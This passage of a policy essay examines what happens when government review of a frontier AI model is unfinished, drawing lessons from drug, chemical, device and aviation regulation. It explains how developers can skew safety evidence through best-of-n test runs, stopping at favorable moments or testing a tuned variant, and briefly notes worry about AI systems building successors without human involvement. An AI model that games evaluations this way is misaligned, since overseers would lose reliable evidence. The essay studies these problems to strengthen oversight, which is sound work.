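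Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, thinks the default in practice is already the opposite of the written one. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), he concedes that no single step created a licensing system. But the export controls showed developers what could happen to a company that displeased the government, and OpenAI then limited its launch on request and waited for approval. Sam Altman had called the limited preview "bad news" and said publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch.

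The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, describing a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Hayes and colleagues add that a voluntary scheme may feel involuntary partly because the federal government is a large customer of the companies it reviews.

If Conner is right, an undecided claim keeps a model off the general market until officials informally signal otherwise. This amounts to refusal by default, but the developer can't appeal as it could after a formal refusal, because the agency hasn't issued a decision. Conner also worries that an administration could use such a system to punish companies it dislikes, and points to the Pentagon's separate fight with Anthropic.

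There is little evidence of a settled system, though. Both cases date from the same month, before the framework existed, and OpenAI expected from the start to launch broadly unless the extra testing raised concerns. But the cases do show that a developer can't assume a review is optional because it is called "voluntary". Conner wants Congress to replace the informal arrangement with a clear process. It might include a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. An unresolved claim could then justify restricting the model, but only for a limited time and for reasons a judge could examine.

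Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants binding law as well. He called for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In late November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation built on five principles. As Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them, government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models, and regulators could block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

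Amodei also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait, which is separate from the 30-day review and doesn't delay public release. The aim is to keep AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement.

The two proposals treat an undecided claim differently. To block a model, a regulator would have to conclude that the risk is unacceptable, so a claim that nobody can settle may not be enough, depending on where the law puts the burden of proof. The wait needs no such conclusion. It applies to every model that is capable enough, whatever the tests show, and so protects against dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for. But when it ends without an extension, the developer may proceed even if every claim about the model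 is still open. (Someone must also decide whether a model is "much more capable", which may itself be in dispute.)

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) collects criticisms of the proposal from several sides. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI calls the waiting periods "too fast". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that reviewing models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. If they are right, nearly every important claim is undecided, and a regulator that can block only proven dangers will let nearly every model through. I don't see how the power to block models solves this problem by itself; a solution would have to come from how the burden of proof is assigned.

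Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will back it, because the only federal bill the company had promoted was much weaker. Under that draft, as described in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. The judge could do so only for an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The draft bars every other agency or official from suspending a model. Inconclusive evidence could hardly ever meet that standard, so in practice the developer would almost always win such cases.

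None of these proposals specifies when the review period starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a forum post by annawang (2026), does so for internal use. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. It could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident. Filing the hash fixes both the starting date and the version under test, and a government review of public releases could use the same method.

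### Bills in Congress

Several bills would give the government more power over AI models, but the published summaries mention no default outcome for an unfinished review. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists the bills under discussion in September. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a way to shut their systems down. Both bills address dangers that have become apparent rather than unresolved claims about a model's safety or capabilities.

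According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, the FRONTIER Act would also require outside assessment of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. These companies would have to hire licensed organisations to judge whether their safety frameworks, if followed, keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. Because this is a continuing assessment of a company's rules, it sets no date by which a particular model passes or fails. Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers mandatory government review of the most advanced models, which would need such a date and a rule for what happens if the review misses it.

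The ban on superintelligent AI proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closest to refusal by default. Their proposal would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place, regardless of the evidence about any individual model.

### Europe, California and China

Other governments have made different choices about whether anyone has to decide before a release:

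| Rules | Decision by an authority before release? | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, as written | No | The developer may release |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No | The developer may release, but its legal duties still apply |
| California's SB 53 | No | The developer may release, but must disclose |
| China's rules for public generative AI services | Yes, in practice | The service waits |

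The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a rule for one kind of undecided claim. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so carries "systemic risk", if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the classification stands unless the Commission is convinced, so inconclusive evidence leaves it in place.

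The provider must then evaluate the model and reduce its risks, but can still sell it. The Commission doesn't have to approve a model before it goes on sale, though it can later restrict the model or have it withdrawn. For "high-risk" products, such as some hiring software, the Act requires a conformity assessment before sale, which the provider carries out itself in most cases.

California's SB 53 has no approval step either. Ziosi and colleagues explain that acting before the evidence is in may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. The law is therefore meant to produce evidence for later laws. A developer can release a model with a claim still unresolved as long as it meets its disclosure duties, and the state learns from what the company publishes and from reports of serious incidents. This works best for harms that start small, because the first incidents then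 come early enough to help, but it offers little protection against a danger whose first incident is a catastrophe.

China's interim measures of 2023 come closest to a licence. They require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, companies wait for registration before they open such a service to the public. The measures have no clause that treats official silence as approval, so an unsettled question delays the launch. They don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so a company can use a powerful system internally while its registration is pending.

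## What have deadlines and automatic approval done in drug and chemical review?

Between 1938 and 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States if the government had not objected within 60 days. AI developers are in a similar position under Executive Order 14409, except that the FDA had the power to refuse a drug. Congress passed the 1938 law behind this rule after a liquid medicine containing a chemical used as antifreeze killed more than 100 people. According to *Certified Safe*, the maker had checked the medicine's flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity.

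### How Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. A month later her supervisors gave her the application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy for a newcomer. In recollections published by the FDA, she says that under the 60-day rule, approval was automatic if the agency had no objection or forgot to respond. Staff got a reminder on the 59th day to make sure a letter had gone out, and Kelsey understood that a drug had once slipped through.

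A reviewer could also declare an application incomplete if she listed its deficiencies, and the 60 days began again when the company resubmitted. A chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer each examined the file, and a gap in any one area was enough to delay the drug. All three found gaps in the thalidomide file. Kelsey's own complaint was that many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. On November 10, 1960, just as the 60 days ran out, she told the manufacturer, Merrell, that its application was incomplete, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* The FDA historian John Swann says in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) that the 60-day period restarted several times.

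Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal about painful nerve damage in people who had taken thalidomide for a long time. Merrell's representative had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it in several phone calls. Kelsey and her colleagues then began to worry that if a few months of the drug could damage an adult's nerves, nine months of exposure might well harm a fetus. Merrell had studied only short use late in pregnancy. It was unwilling to run a longer study and offered a warning label instead.

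The review had been open since September 1960 when news of severe birth defects arrived from Europe in November 1961. By then the drug was available in more than 20 countries, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

Kelsey withheld approval because Merrell had not proven that thalidomide was safe. She did not have to show that it was dangerous, and she was not looking for limb defects. The delay helped because people in other countries were already taking the drug and their doctors were reporting what happened. Without those reports, Merrell might eventually have filled the gaps she had listed. The approach also required a reviewer who would keep writing unwelcome letters to a company that wanted its sedative on sale by Christmas.

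The FDA controlled sales, but Merrell had handed thalidomide to many American doctors as advance publicity and told them not to bother much about keeping records. The agency discovered how widely the drug had spread only after Merrell withdrew it. *Certified Safe* reports that thalidomide caused 17 abnormal births in the United States.

Congress reversed the default in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. A company could not sell a new drug until the FDA had approved it, and had to show that the drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA got 180 days to review an application instead of 60. If it missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market, so an unresolved claim no longer led to automatic approval.

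### Chemicals: from silence to a finding

American law on industrial chemicals made a similar change half a century later. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it began making a new chemical. The EPA could extend the period by up to 90 days. If it took no action, the company could go ahead. The company had to submit any safety data it already had, but it didn't have to generate more.

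To restrict a chemical for lack of data, the EPA had to find that the information was insufficient. It also had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies would make enough of it to cause substantial exposure. The EPA often had trouble supporting a finding about risk when it had hardly any data, so a company could benefit from not having run the tests.

The Lautenberg Act of 2016 amended the law so that the EPA must reach a finding on every new chemical before production begins:

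| The EPA's finding | What follows |
|---|---|
| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | The EPA must act to protect against the risk, by a ban if necessary |
| The information is insufficient for a reasoned evaluation | The EPA must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical |
| The chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or production and exposure will be substantial | The EPA must issue the same kind of order |
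| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | The company may start production |

The finding of insufficient information is a legal version of "inconclusive." The EPA can make it without any evidence that the chemical is harmful, and a company can't treat the absence of bad results as a good result. The finding leads to an order, whereas an inconclusive result in AI review usually has no consequence. The order often lets the company make the chemical under conditions, such as a volume limit or protective equipment for workers, and it may require tests. If the EPA misses the deadline, it generally has to refund the company's fee, but it must still make a finding, and the company has to wait until it does.

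It is hard to decide how strict the order should be, because the law requires the EPA to limit the chemical as far as necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk, even though the agency has just found that it can't properly evaluate the risk. The EPA relies on computer models and data about similar chemicals. These may be good enough to choose sensible precautions, but two competent reviewers could easily choose different ones.

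The reform also slowed the process. Cases piled up within months because the EPA now had to write a finding for chemicals it would once have let through without one. It has missed the 90-day limit for most notices since then. Companies often agree to suspend the review period while they supply more data, because the EPA may otherwise issue a restrictive order. Manufacturers complain that the delays keep new chemicals off the market while older and sometimes more harmful ones remain in use.

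The EPA has also changed what its most favorable finding covers. For a time, it would find that a chemical was "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk in the uses the company intended, and address other foreseeable uses through a separate rule. In March 2021 it announced that it would stop doing this, so doubts about those other uses would again lead to an order. An AI developer can similarly claim only that a model is safe in its planned use, which is much easier to support than a claim that covers every use a customer might find.

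### What deadlines did to the timing of drug approvals

The 1962 law gave the FDA 180 days to review a drug but set no real penalty for missing that deadline, and by 1991 the average review took 33 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies began to pay fees for reviews, and in return the FDA agreed to finish nine in ten of them on time. The deadline was 12 months for standard drugs (cut to 10 in 1997) and six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments or treat conditions that have no satisfactory treatment.

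If the FDA misses a deadline under this system, the drug stays unapproved and the agency could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees. The American experience after 1992 therefore shows how time pressure affects a reviewer even when products stay off the market until the reviewer decides.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) covers 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. It estimates, for each month of a review, how likely the FDA was to approve a drug it had not yet approved. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four, and nearly twelve times as likely as in month eight. Before the deadlines, approval was less likely in month six than in month four or month eight.

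Standard drugs followed much the same pattern. Approvals peaked in month 12 under the original deadline and in month 10 after Congress shortened it. Changes in the drugs themselves are unlikely to explain a two-month shift in 1997, so the shorter deadline almost certainly caused it.

The FDA has an incentive to hurry because Congress and the companies can see at once that a decision is late, while a bad approval may take years to come to light, if it ever does. Once the agency has missed the deadline for a drug, it has less reason to rush. A reviewer can also meet the deadline by refusing the application, which sends the company away to do more work. Carpenter and colleagues left refused drugs out of their sample, partly because the FDA doesn't consistently release data on them, so their study can't measure how many sound drugs the deadlines delayed in this way.

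### Whether the rush made drugs less safe

The effect on safety is more disputed. In the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if its maker withdrew it for safety reasons or if it later received a boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. By their first count, 14% of the drugs approved shortly before the deadline had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others.

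The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted to omitting four or five boxed warnings but replied that the FDA's own records were missing others. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others, or about 13 drugs and 11 drugs. Chance alone would rarely produce so wide a gap, but the correction cut the ratio between the two rates from nearly five to three, and reclassifying a few more drugs would change it again.

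The 2012 study extended the work to 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the year, the company's experience and whether the drug had priority. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with the rest. Both estimates are imprecise. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 8.7 for boxed warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the effect on withdrawals could be modest or very large.

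Drugs approved near the deadline might have had more problems later even if nobody had rushed, because reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early, while a doubtful one is likely to take them up to the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues matched drugs on several characteristics and also compared the near-deadline approvals with drugs approved at the same point in a review before 1992. Both checks supported their result, but neither can account for differences that reviewers saw and the researchers didn't.

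In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the 2012 study had omitted obvious confounding variables and that its data still contained clear errors. When they reran the analysis with cleaned data, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) then used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs, of which 11 had safety withdrawals and 30 received new boxed warnings. The time between a drug's approval and the FDA's deadline predicted neither outcome. Priority drugs were 3.51 times as likely to receive a later boxed warning, which suggests that the kind of drug matters more than the date of the decision.

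These critics were defending their own agency's decisions, though they had better records than anyone outside it. The more important limitation is that so few drugs had serious problems that a study of this size can easily miss a real effect. Failing to find one is therefore weak evidence that the deadlines did no harm.

In the same year, an independent team did find a link. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near the deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). The team used a broader definition of a safety event, which may explain part of the difference from the FDA's result. Nearly half of the 123 events were FDA safety communications, and only three were withdrawals. Products reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as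 many events as the rest. Quick decisions are apparently not dangerous in themselves, presumably because the quickest ones tend to concern the clearest applications.

Public holidays help separate the effect of deadlines from that of doubtful drugs, because their timing is unrelated to how hard a drug is to assess. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) collected approvals from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, and found that 18.64% came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries but not in the United States or Europe. No law sets these dates as deadlines, and Cohen and colleagues think reviewers are trying to finish pending work before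 them.

Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more reports of harm, including deaths, and the December effect was stronger in years when the regulator had approved few drugs before December. The December drugs were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications to get a December decision. Reports of harm are a rough measure, since a widely used drug attracts more of them, but Cohen and colleagues got similar results for American drugs when they adjusted for use.

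The studies leave little doubt that deadlines bunch decisions. The bunching probably makes some decisions worse, but this is not proven, and nobody has a dependable estimate of how much worse. If it does, much of the damage probably occurs in the last weeks, when the FDA settles the wording of the label and consults outside experts. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that they had too little time at this stage, and the inspectors reported a rush to finalize labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee. A hurried reviewer may rightly approve a drug but give it the wrong dose or leave out a warning.

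### The case for deadlines

The average FDA review took 19 months in 2001, down from 33 months a decade earlier. For a patient with no good alternative, the shorter wait can matter more than a later change to the label. Some of the speedup is due to the fees, because the FDA's drug center more than doubled its staff between 1981 and 2005, and no one can cleanly separate the effect of the extra reviewers from the effect of the deadlines.

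If the rush caused the whole difference between 15% and 5% in the corrected 2008 figures, deadlines would account for about nine drugs with severe safety problems, out of 314 approved over 13 years. Many of those drugs would have stayed on the market with a stronger warning. Deadlines also gave patients earlier access to all the useful drugs among the 314. Cohen and colleagues estimate much greater harm from rushed reviews, between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they describe this as a back-of-the-envelope figure. They also point out that if regulators are too cautious in general, a hurried review may do more good than harm.

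Some economists think regulators are too cautious. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argues that strict review deprives patients of treatments now and leads companies to develop fewer drugs later, because approval is so slow and expensive. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) cites the rapid approval of COVID-19 vaccines as a sign of what faster procedures can do. As in the beta-blocker case, the people harmed by late access are hard to count. Reviewers therefore have reason to give them more weight than their visibility suggests, though how much more is unclear.

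Patients' groups had campaigned for faster drug approval, but some of their members later regretted it. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who lamented that campaigners and regulators, with the best intentions, had let toxic drugs onto the market without rigorous evidence that they worked.

Even Carpenter doesn't want to abolish the deadlines. In Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (2008), he said that other mechanisms might strike a better balance than strict deadlines. Cohen and colleagues propose spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or giving some drugs approved in a busy period another review before they go on sale. Review speed also depends on more than deadlines. Tabarrok's *An FDA Report Card* found wide differences in performance among the FDA's 12 drug review divisions.

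### What carries over to AI

Decisions in AI review would almost certainly bunch up before deadlines too, since this has happened under different laws in several countries, and even around dates that had no legal force. An AI agency with 30 days to decide should expect to make a large share of its decisions in the last few days, and the work it leaves until then is the most likely to suffer. For drugs that work was the label, and for an AI model it would probably be the terms of release, such as who gets access and which safeguards must stay on.

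Kelsey's experience applies less fully to AI. Her delay was valuable because thalidomide was already in use abroad. Developers usually release an AI model in many countries at once, so a government that holds one back can't count on learning from its use elsewhere. It could learn something from use inside the company or by a small group of partners, if someone keeps better records than Merrell's doctors did. An AI reviewer would also need Kelsey's power to call a file incomplete, which the executive order doesn't provide.

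The chemical law may be the more useful precedent, because the EPA can find that it has insufficient information even if no evidence of harm emerges before the deadline. The EPA can also compare a new chemical with similar ones that people have studied for years. An AI reviewer can compare a model with its predecessors, but that comparison is least reliable when the reviewer most needs it, just after a model has gained a new ability.

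Researchers could study drug deadlines only because drugs stay on the market for a long time. In Downing and colleagues' sample, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years. A leading AI model may be obsolete within months, and its developer may have changed its safeguards several times by then. The 88 near-deadline approvals in the 2008 study also took 13 years to accumulate, and they still didn't settle the argument. Governments will probably have to set review deadlines for AI without ever getting comparable evidence on whether those deadlines cause harm.

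Delay also matters more for a model than for a drug, because a model is replaced sooner. A drug that reaches patients 14 months late may still help them for decades. OpenAI released Astra eight weeks after the government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. Users lose less than patients might, since they still have the previous model while they wait. But if the government had started a 30-day clock on the day it cleared GPT-5.6, and restarted it once, as Kelsey did with her 60 days, GPT-5.6 would have reached the public after Astra, the model that replaced it.

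## Can evidence supplied by the developer close a gap quickly?

When Frances Kelsey found gaps in the thalidomide application, she had to send the whole thing back. In a completion route, the reviewer instead names the unresolved claim and the evidence that would settle it, and pauses the review clock. The developer responds by a set date, and the reviewer then decides on that claim alone.

An earlier example was the claim that a model completes a simulated network intrusion in under 2% of attempts. After 60 straight failures, the reviewer can only put the rate below about 4.9%. The reviewer could ask the developer for 89 more attempts within ten days, using the planned release version and tools chosen by the reviewer. The reviewer should state in advance what each result will mean. No successes in all 149 attempts would substantiate the claim, and seven or more would refute it. One to six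 successes would leave it open, and the side with the burden of proof would lose.

### How the FDA does it for medical devices

Many medical devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker compares its device with one already on sale. Under FDA guidance (2022), by day 60 the agency normally clears the device, offers to resolve the remaining questions informally, or lists the deficiencies in a request for additional information. The request stops the FDA's 90-day clock, and the company has 180 calendar days to answer.

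The answer has to cover every deficiency. If the company leaves one out, the clock stays stopped and the 180 days keep running from the date of the original request, so a company gains nothing by answering in fragments. If no complete answer arrives in time, the FDA treats the file as withdrawn and the company has to start again. (A Federal Register (2022) notice gives 360 days for devices that need full premarket approval.)

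A company therefore can't get its device on the market without answering the FDA, and an ambiguous answer may not be enough. The FDA can refuse a device with new technology because its performance data are "inadequate or inconclusive", even if no test has shown it to be worse than the older one. NIH's *Additional Information Requests* (2024) explains that companies can ask the FDA to comment on a planned answer before they submit it. This makes them less likely to spend months on a test that the reviewer won't accept.

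FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) reports that the agency accepted 3,462 of the files it received in fiscal year 2024. By June 2026, it had cleared 2,886 devices and refused 141. Companies had withdrawn 230 files, and the FDA had deleted another 195, which it does when a company doesn't answer in full and on time.

The update's figures imply that roughly 60% to 69% of files received a formal request, though it doesn't report the share directly. At least 60% of the files that reached a decision spent 18 days or more waiting for the company, and the average of 1.69 review cycles per file rules out a share much above 69%. Innolitics, a company that helps device makers answer these requests, puts the share at about two-thirds.

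At the FDA, evidence supplied by the developer closes most gaps, but not very quickly. The average file spent 75 days with the FDA and 69 with the company. Since roughly a third of files never went on hold, the others must have been on hold for about 100 to 115 days on average. Work also clusters near the deadlines. More than half of the FDA's first substantive replies came between day 57 and day 60, and more than half of its decisions between day 85 and day 90. A reviewer of an AI system who has 30 days and sends the first request on day 28 will need the power to pause the review deadline.

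The results are much worse for novel devices, which have no older device to be compared with. The FDA accepted 72 such files from the same year and granted 29, or 40%, compared with 83% for the 510(k) files. It refused 18, companies withdrew 13, and 12 lapsed. The average file took 248 days, and the company had it for about half that time. The devices themselves must explain some of the difference in results, but missing evidence is also harder to specify when nobody has reviewed a similar product. A frontier model with a new ability probably has more in common with these devices than with the average 510(k) file.

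A reviewer can also ask for too much evidence. Henry and Ottaviani's model predicts this, because the reviewer doesn't pay for the research. American law requires the FDA to request only the least burdensome evidence that is sufficient. Citeline's *Least Burdensome Additional-Info Requests?* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA needed formal metrics to show that it was following this rule.

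### Why reviewers depend on the developer

Only the developer has the model's weights, the versions without safeguards, and the records of its behavior in internal use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Such sources rarely show the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened a bad result.

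Developers are also faster. OpenAI's staff settled the question about Astra's cyber capability in 25 days, while an outside team might spend much of that time arranging access. And if a public agency had to pay for every set of long tasks, at a million dollars or more each, its budget would limit how many claims it could settle.

The developer also decides what to send. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. Outside testing only partly avoids this pressure, since developers can influence when it happens, what it covers and what the testers publish.

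### How true results can mislead

Suppose a developer has to show, with 95% confidence, that its safeguards let through fewer than 5% of attack requests. A clean run of 59 requests is enough, because a model with a 5% leak rate would refuse 59 in a row only 4.8% of the time. This developer's true rate is 5%. It runs ten sets of 59 requests and will send the reviewer a clean set if it gets one. The chance that at least one of the ten is clean is:

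1 − (1 − 0.048)^10 ≈ 39%

A model that should pass one time in 20 now passes two times in five, and every number in the submission is true.

A reviewer can conclude less from a clean test set, meaning 59 requests with no leaks, if the developer ran several sets and submitted only the best. A reviewer might start out thinking that leak rates of 5% and 1% are equally likely. A model with a 1% rate produces a clean set 55% of the time, compared with about 5% of the time for a model with a 5% rate. If the developer ran only one set, a clean result therefore favors the lower rate by about 11 to 1 and leaves an 8% chance that the rate is 5%. If the developer picked the best of ten sets, the same result favors the lower rate by only 2.6 to 1, and the chance that the rate is 5% is 28%. The reviewer can't tell these cases apart without knowing how many sets the developer ran. The results of all ten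 sets would almost certainly show which rate is correct, since a 5% rate means about 30 leaks in 590 requests and a 1% rate means about six.

A developer's evidence can be skewed without anyone intending it. An engineer who sees a bad result may look for a bug in the test, find one, and rerun the test, but is much less likely to look for bugs after a good result.

Stopping at a favorable moment has a similar effect. If the developer keeps sending requests until the model refuses 59 in a row, a model with a 5% leak rate will reach that streak after about 390 requests on average. Wald's test can also stop early, but it counts every leak and fixes its stopping boundaries in advance.

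Developers can also select results cautiously, as Anthropic did when it took the highest score from several snapshots of Opus 4.6. But a developer who wants to show that a model can't do something is tempted to stop improving the prompts and tools once the model has failed.

Developers sometimes test one version and release another. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick placed second on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes on pairs of anonymous answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the public version ranked around thirtieth. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. A developer could choose among variants in the same way before a safety review.

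### What sponsored research shows

Drug trials provide some of the best measurements of selective reporting, because the FDA holds results that journals never printed. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared FDA and journal records for 74 trials of 12 drugs. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published in a form that suggested a positive result, and three were published as negative or unclear. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered 51% of all 74 positive.

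In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh and colleagues (2017) pooled comparisons of company-funded drug and device studies with other studies. The company-funded studies reported favorable results 27% more often and favorable conclusions 34% more often. They were no worse by the usual measures of quality, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment.

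Part of the gap may not be due to bias, since companies may choose to test products that they have good reason to expect will work. But most of the bias in the antidepressant trials came from which trials were published and how their reports presented the results, so a reviewer who checked only whether each submitted test was well run would have missed it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators go further and let the maker do part of the review. Boeing employees acting for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checked much of the company's own work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

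Boeing first designed its MCAS software for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It later extended the software to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had sent the FAA no certification documents detailing this change. The agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not and were relying on an analysis of the earlier, weaker version.

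The House Transportation Committee's final report, also from 2020, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in that role had perceived undue pressure.

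The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign regulators, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. Another official committee, which reported to the transportation secretary in January 2020, still considered the certification system effective and supported delegation. Its case was reasonable, because flying had become much safer during decades of delegated review and the FAA had too few specialists to do all the work itself.

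The inquiries show that the regulator has to hear about every important change to the product and every bad result, and the FAA's certification engineers heard about neither. The inquiries don't show that a maker should never test its own product.

### What each safeguard catches

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan fixed in advance | Stopping at a good moment, moving the pass mark | A weak plan, or private trial runs before the developer files it |
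| Full logs | Runs that the developer left out of its summary | Runs that never entered the log |
| Reviewer repeats a sample | Wrong scores, the wrong version | Faults in the design of the test |
| Outside auditor | Weak elicitation, pressure on staff | Whatever the contract puts out of reach |
| Penalties for false statements | Lies that somebody discovers | A favorable choice among true facts |

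A developer can easily get around a test plan if it can run the tests before filing the plan. In the example with ten sets, it could run all ten privately and then file a plan to test the set that gave a clean result. The reviewer can prevent this by choosing new requests after the developer has filed the plan and fixed the model version.

Logs help only if they are complete, so a reviewer needs something to check them against. For AI, that could be the server's count of the requests it processed. Under the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Withdrawal of a De Novo request*, the FDA treats a De Novo request for a novel device as withdrawn if the company doesn't let inspectors visit its facilities and copy and verify records.

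Checking a sample takes little work. If the developer has scored 5% of its runs wrongly, a reviewer who rereads 59 randomly chosen transcripts has a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and the sample size needed is nearly the same whether the log holds a thousand runs or a million. Rereading is better than rerunning for finding scoring errors, because a model may answer the same request differently the second time. But the reviewer should also rerun some tests on the released version, since they can't detect a later change to the model from old transcripts.

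Penalties mostly work by deterrence. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The settlement came after both crashes, and a jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts statements a developer made reasonably and in good faith. A developer who sincerely believes that its nine bad runs had bugs would probably avoid a fine, and the fine is small compared with the revenue from a leading model.

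### AI auditing at the end of 2026

Outside auditors could check much of this if they get enough access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first was best practice when they published the proposal in January 2026, and it depends heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more access to private information and assess the company as a whole. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues considered the third and fourth levels not yet feasible.

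An auditor working at the levels now available can therefore make selective reporting harder but can't rule it out. Apollo's four months inside OpenAI are probably closer to the second level than the first, though OpenAI's control over confidential material still limits what outsiders will learn. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including Apollo and METR, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. That makes their admission about the top two levels more credible.

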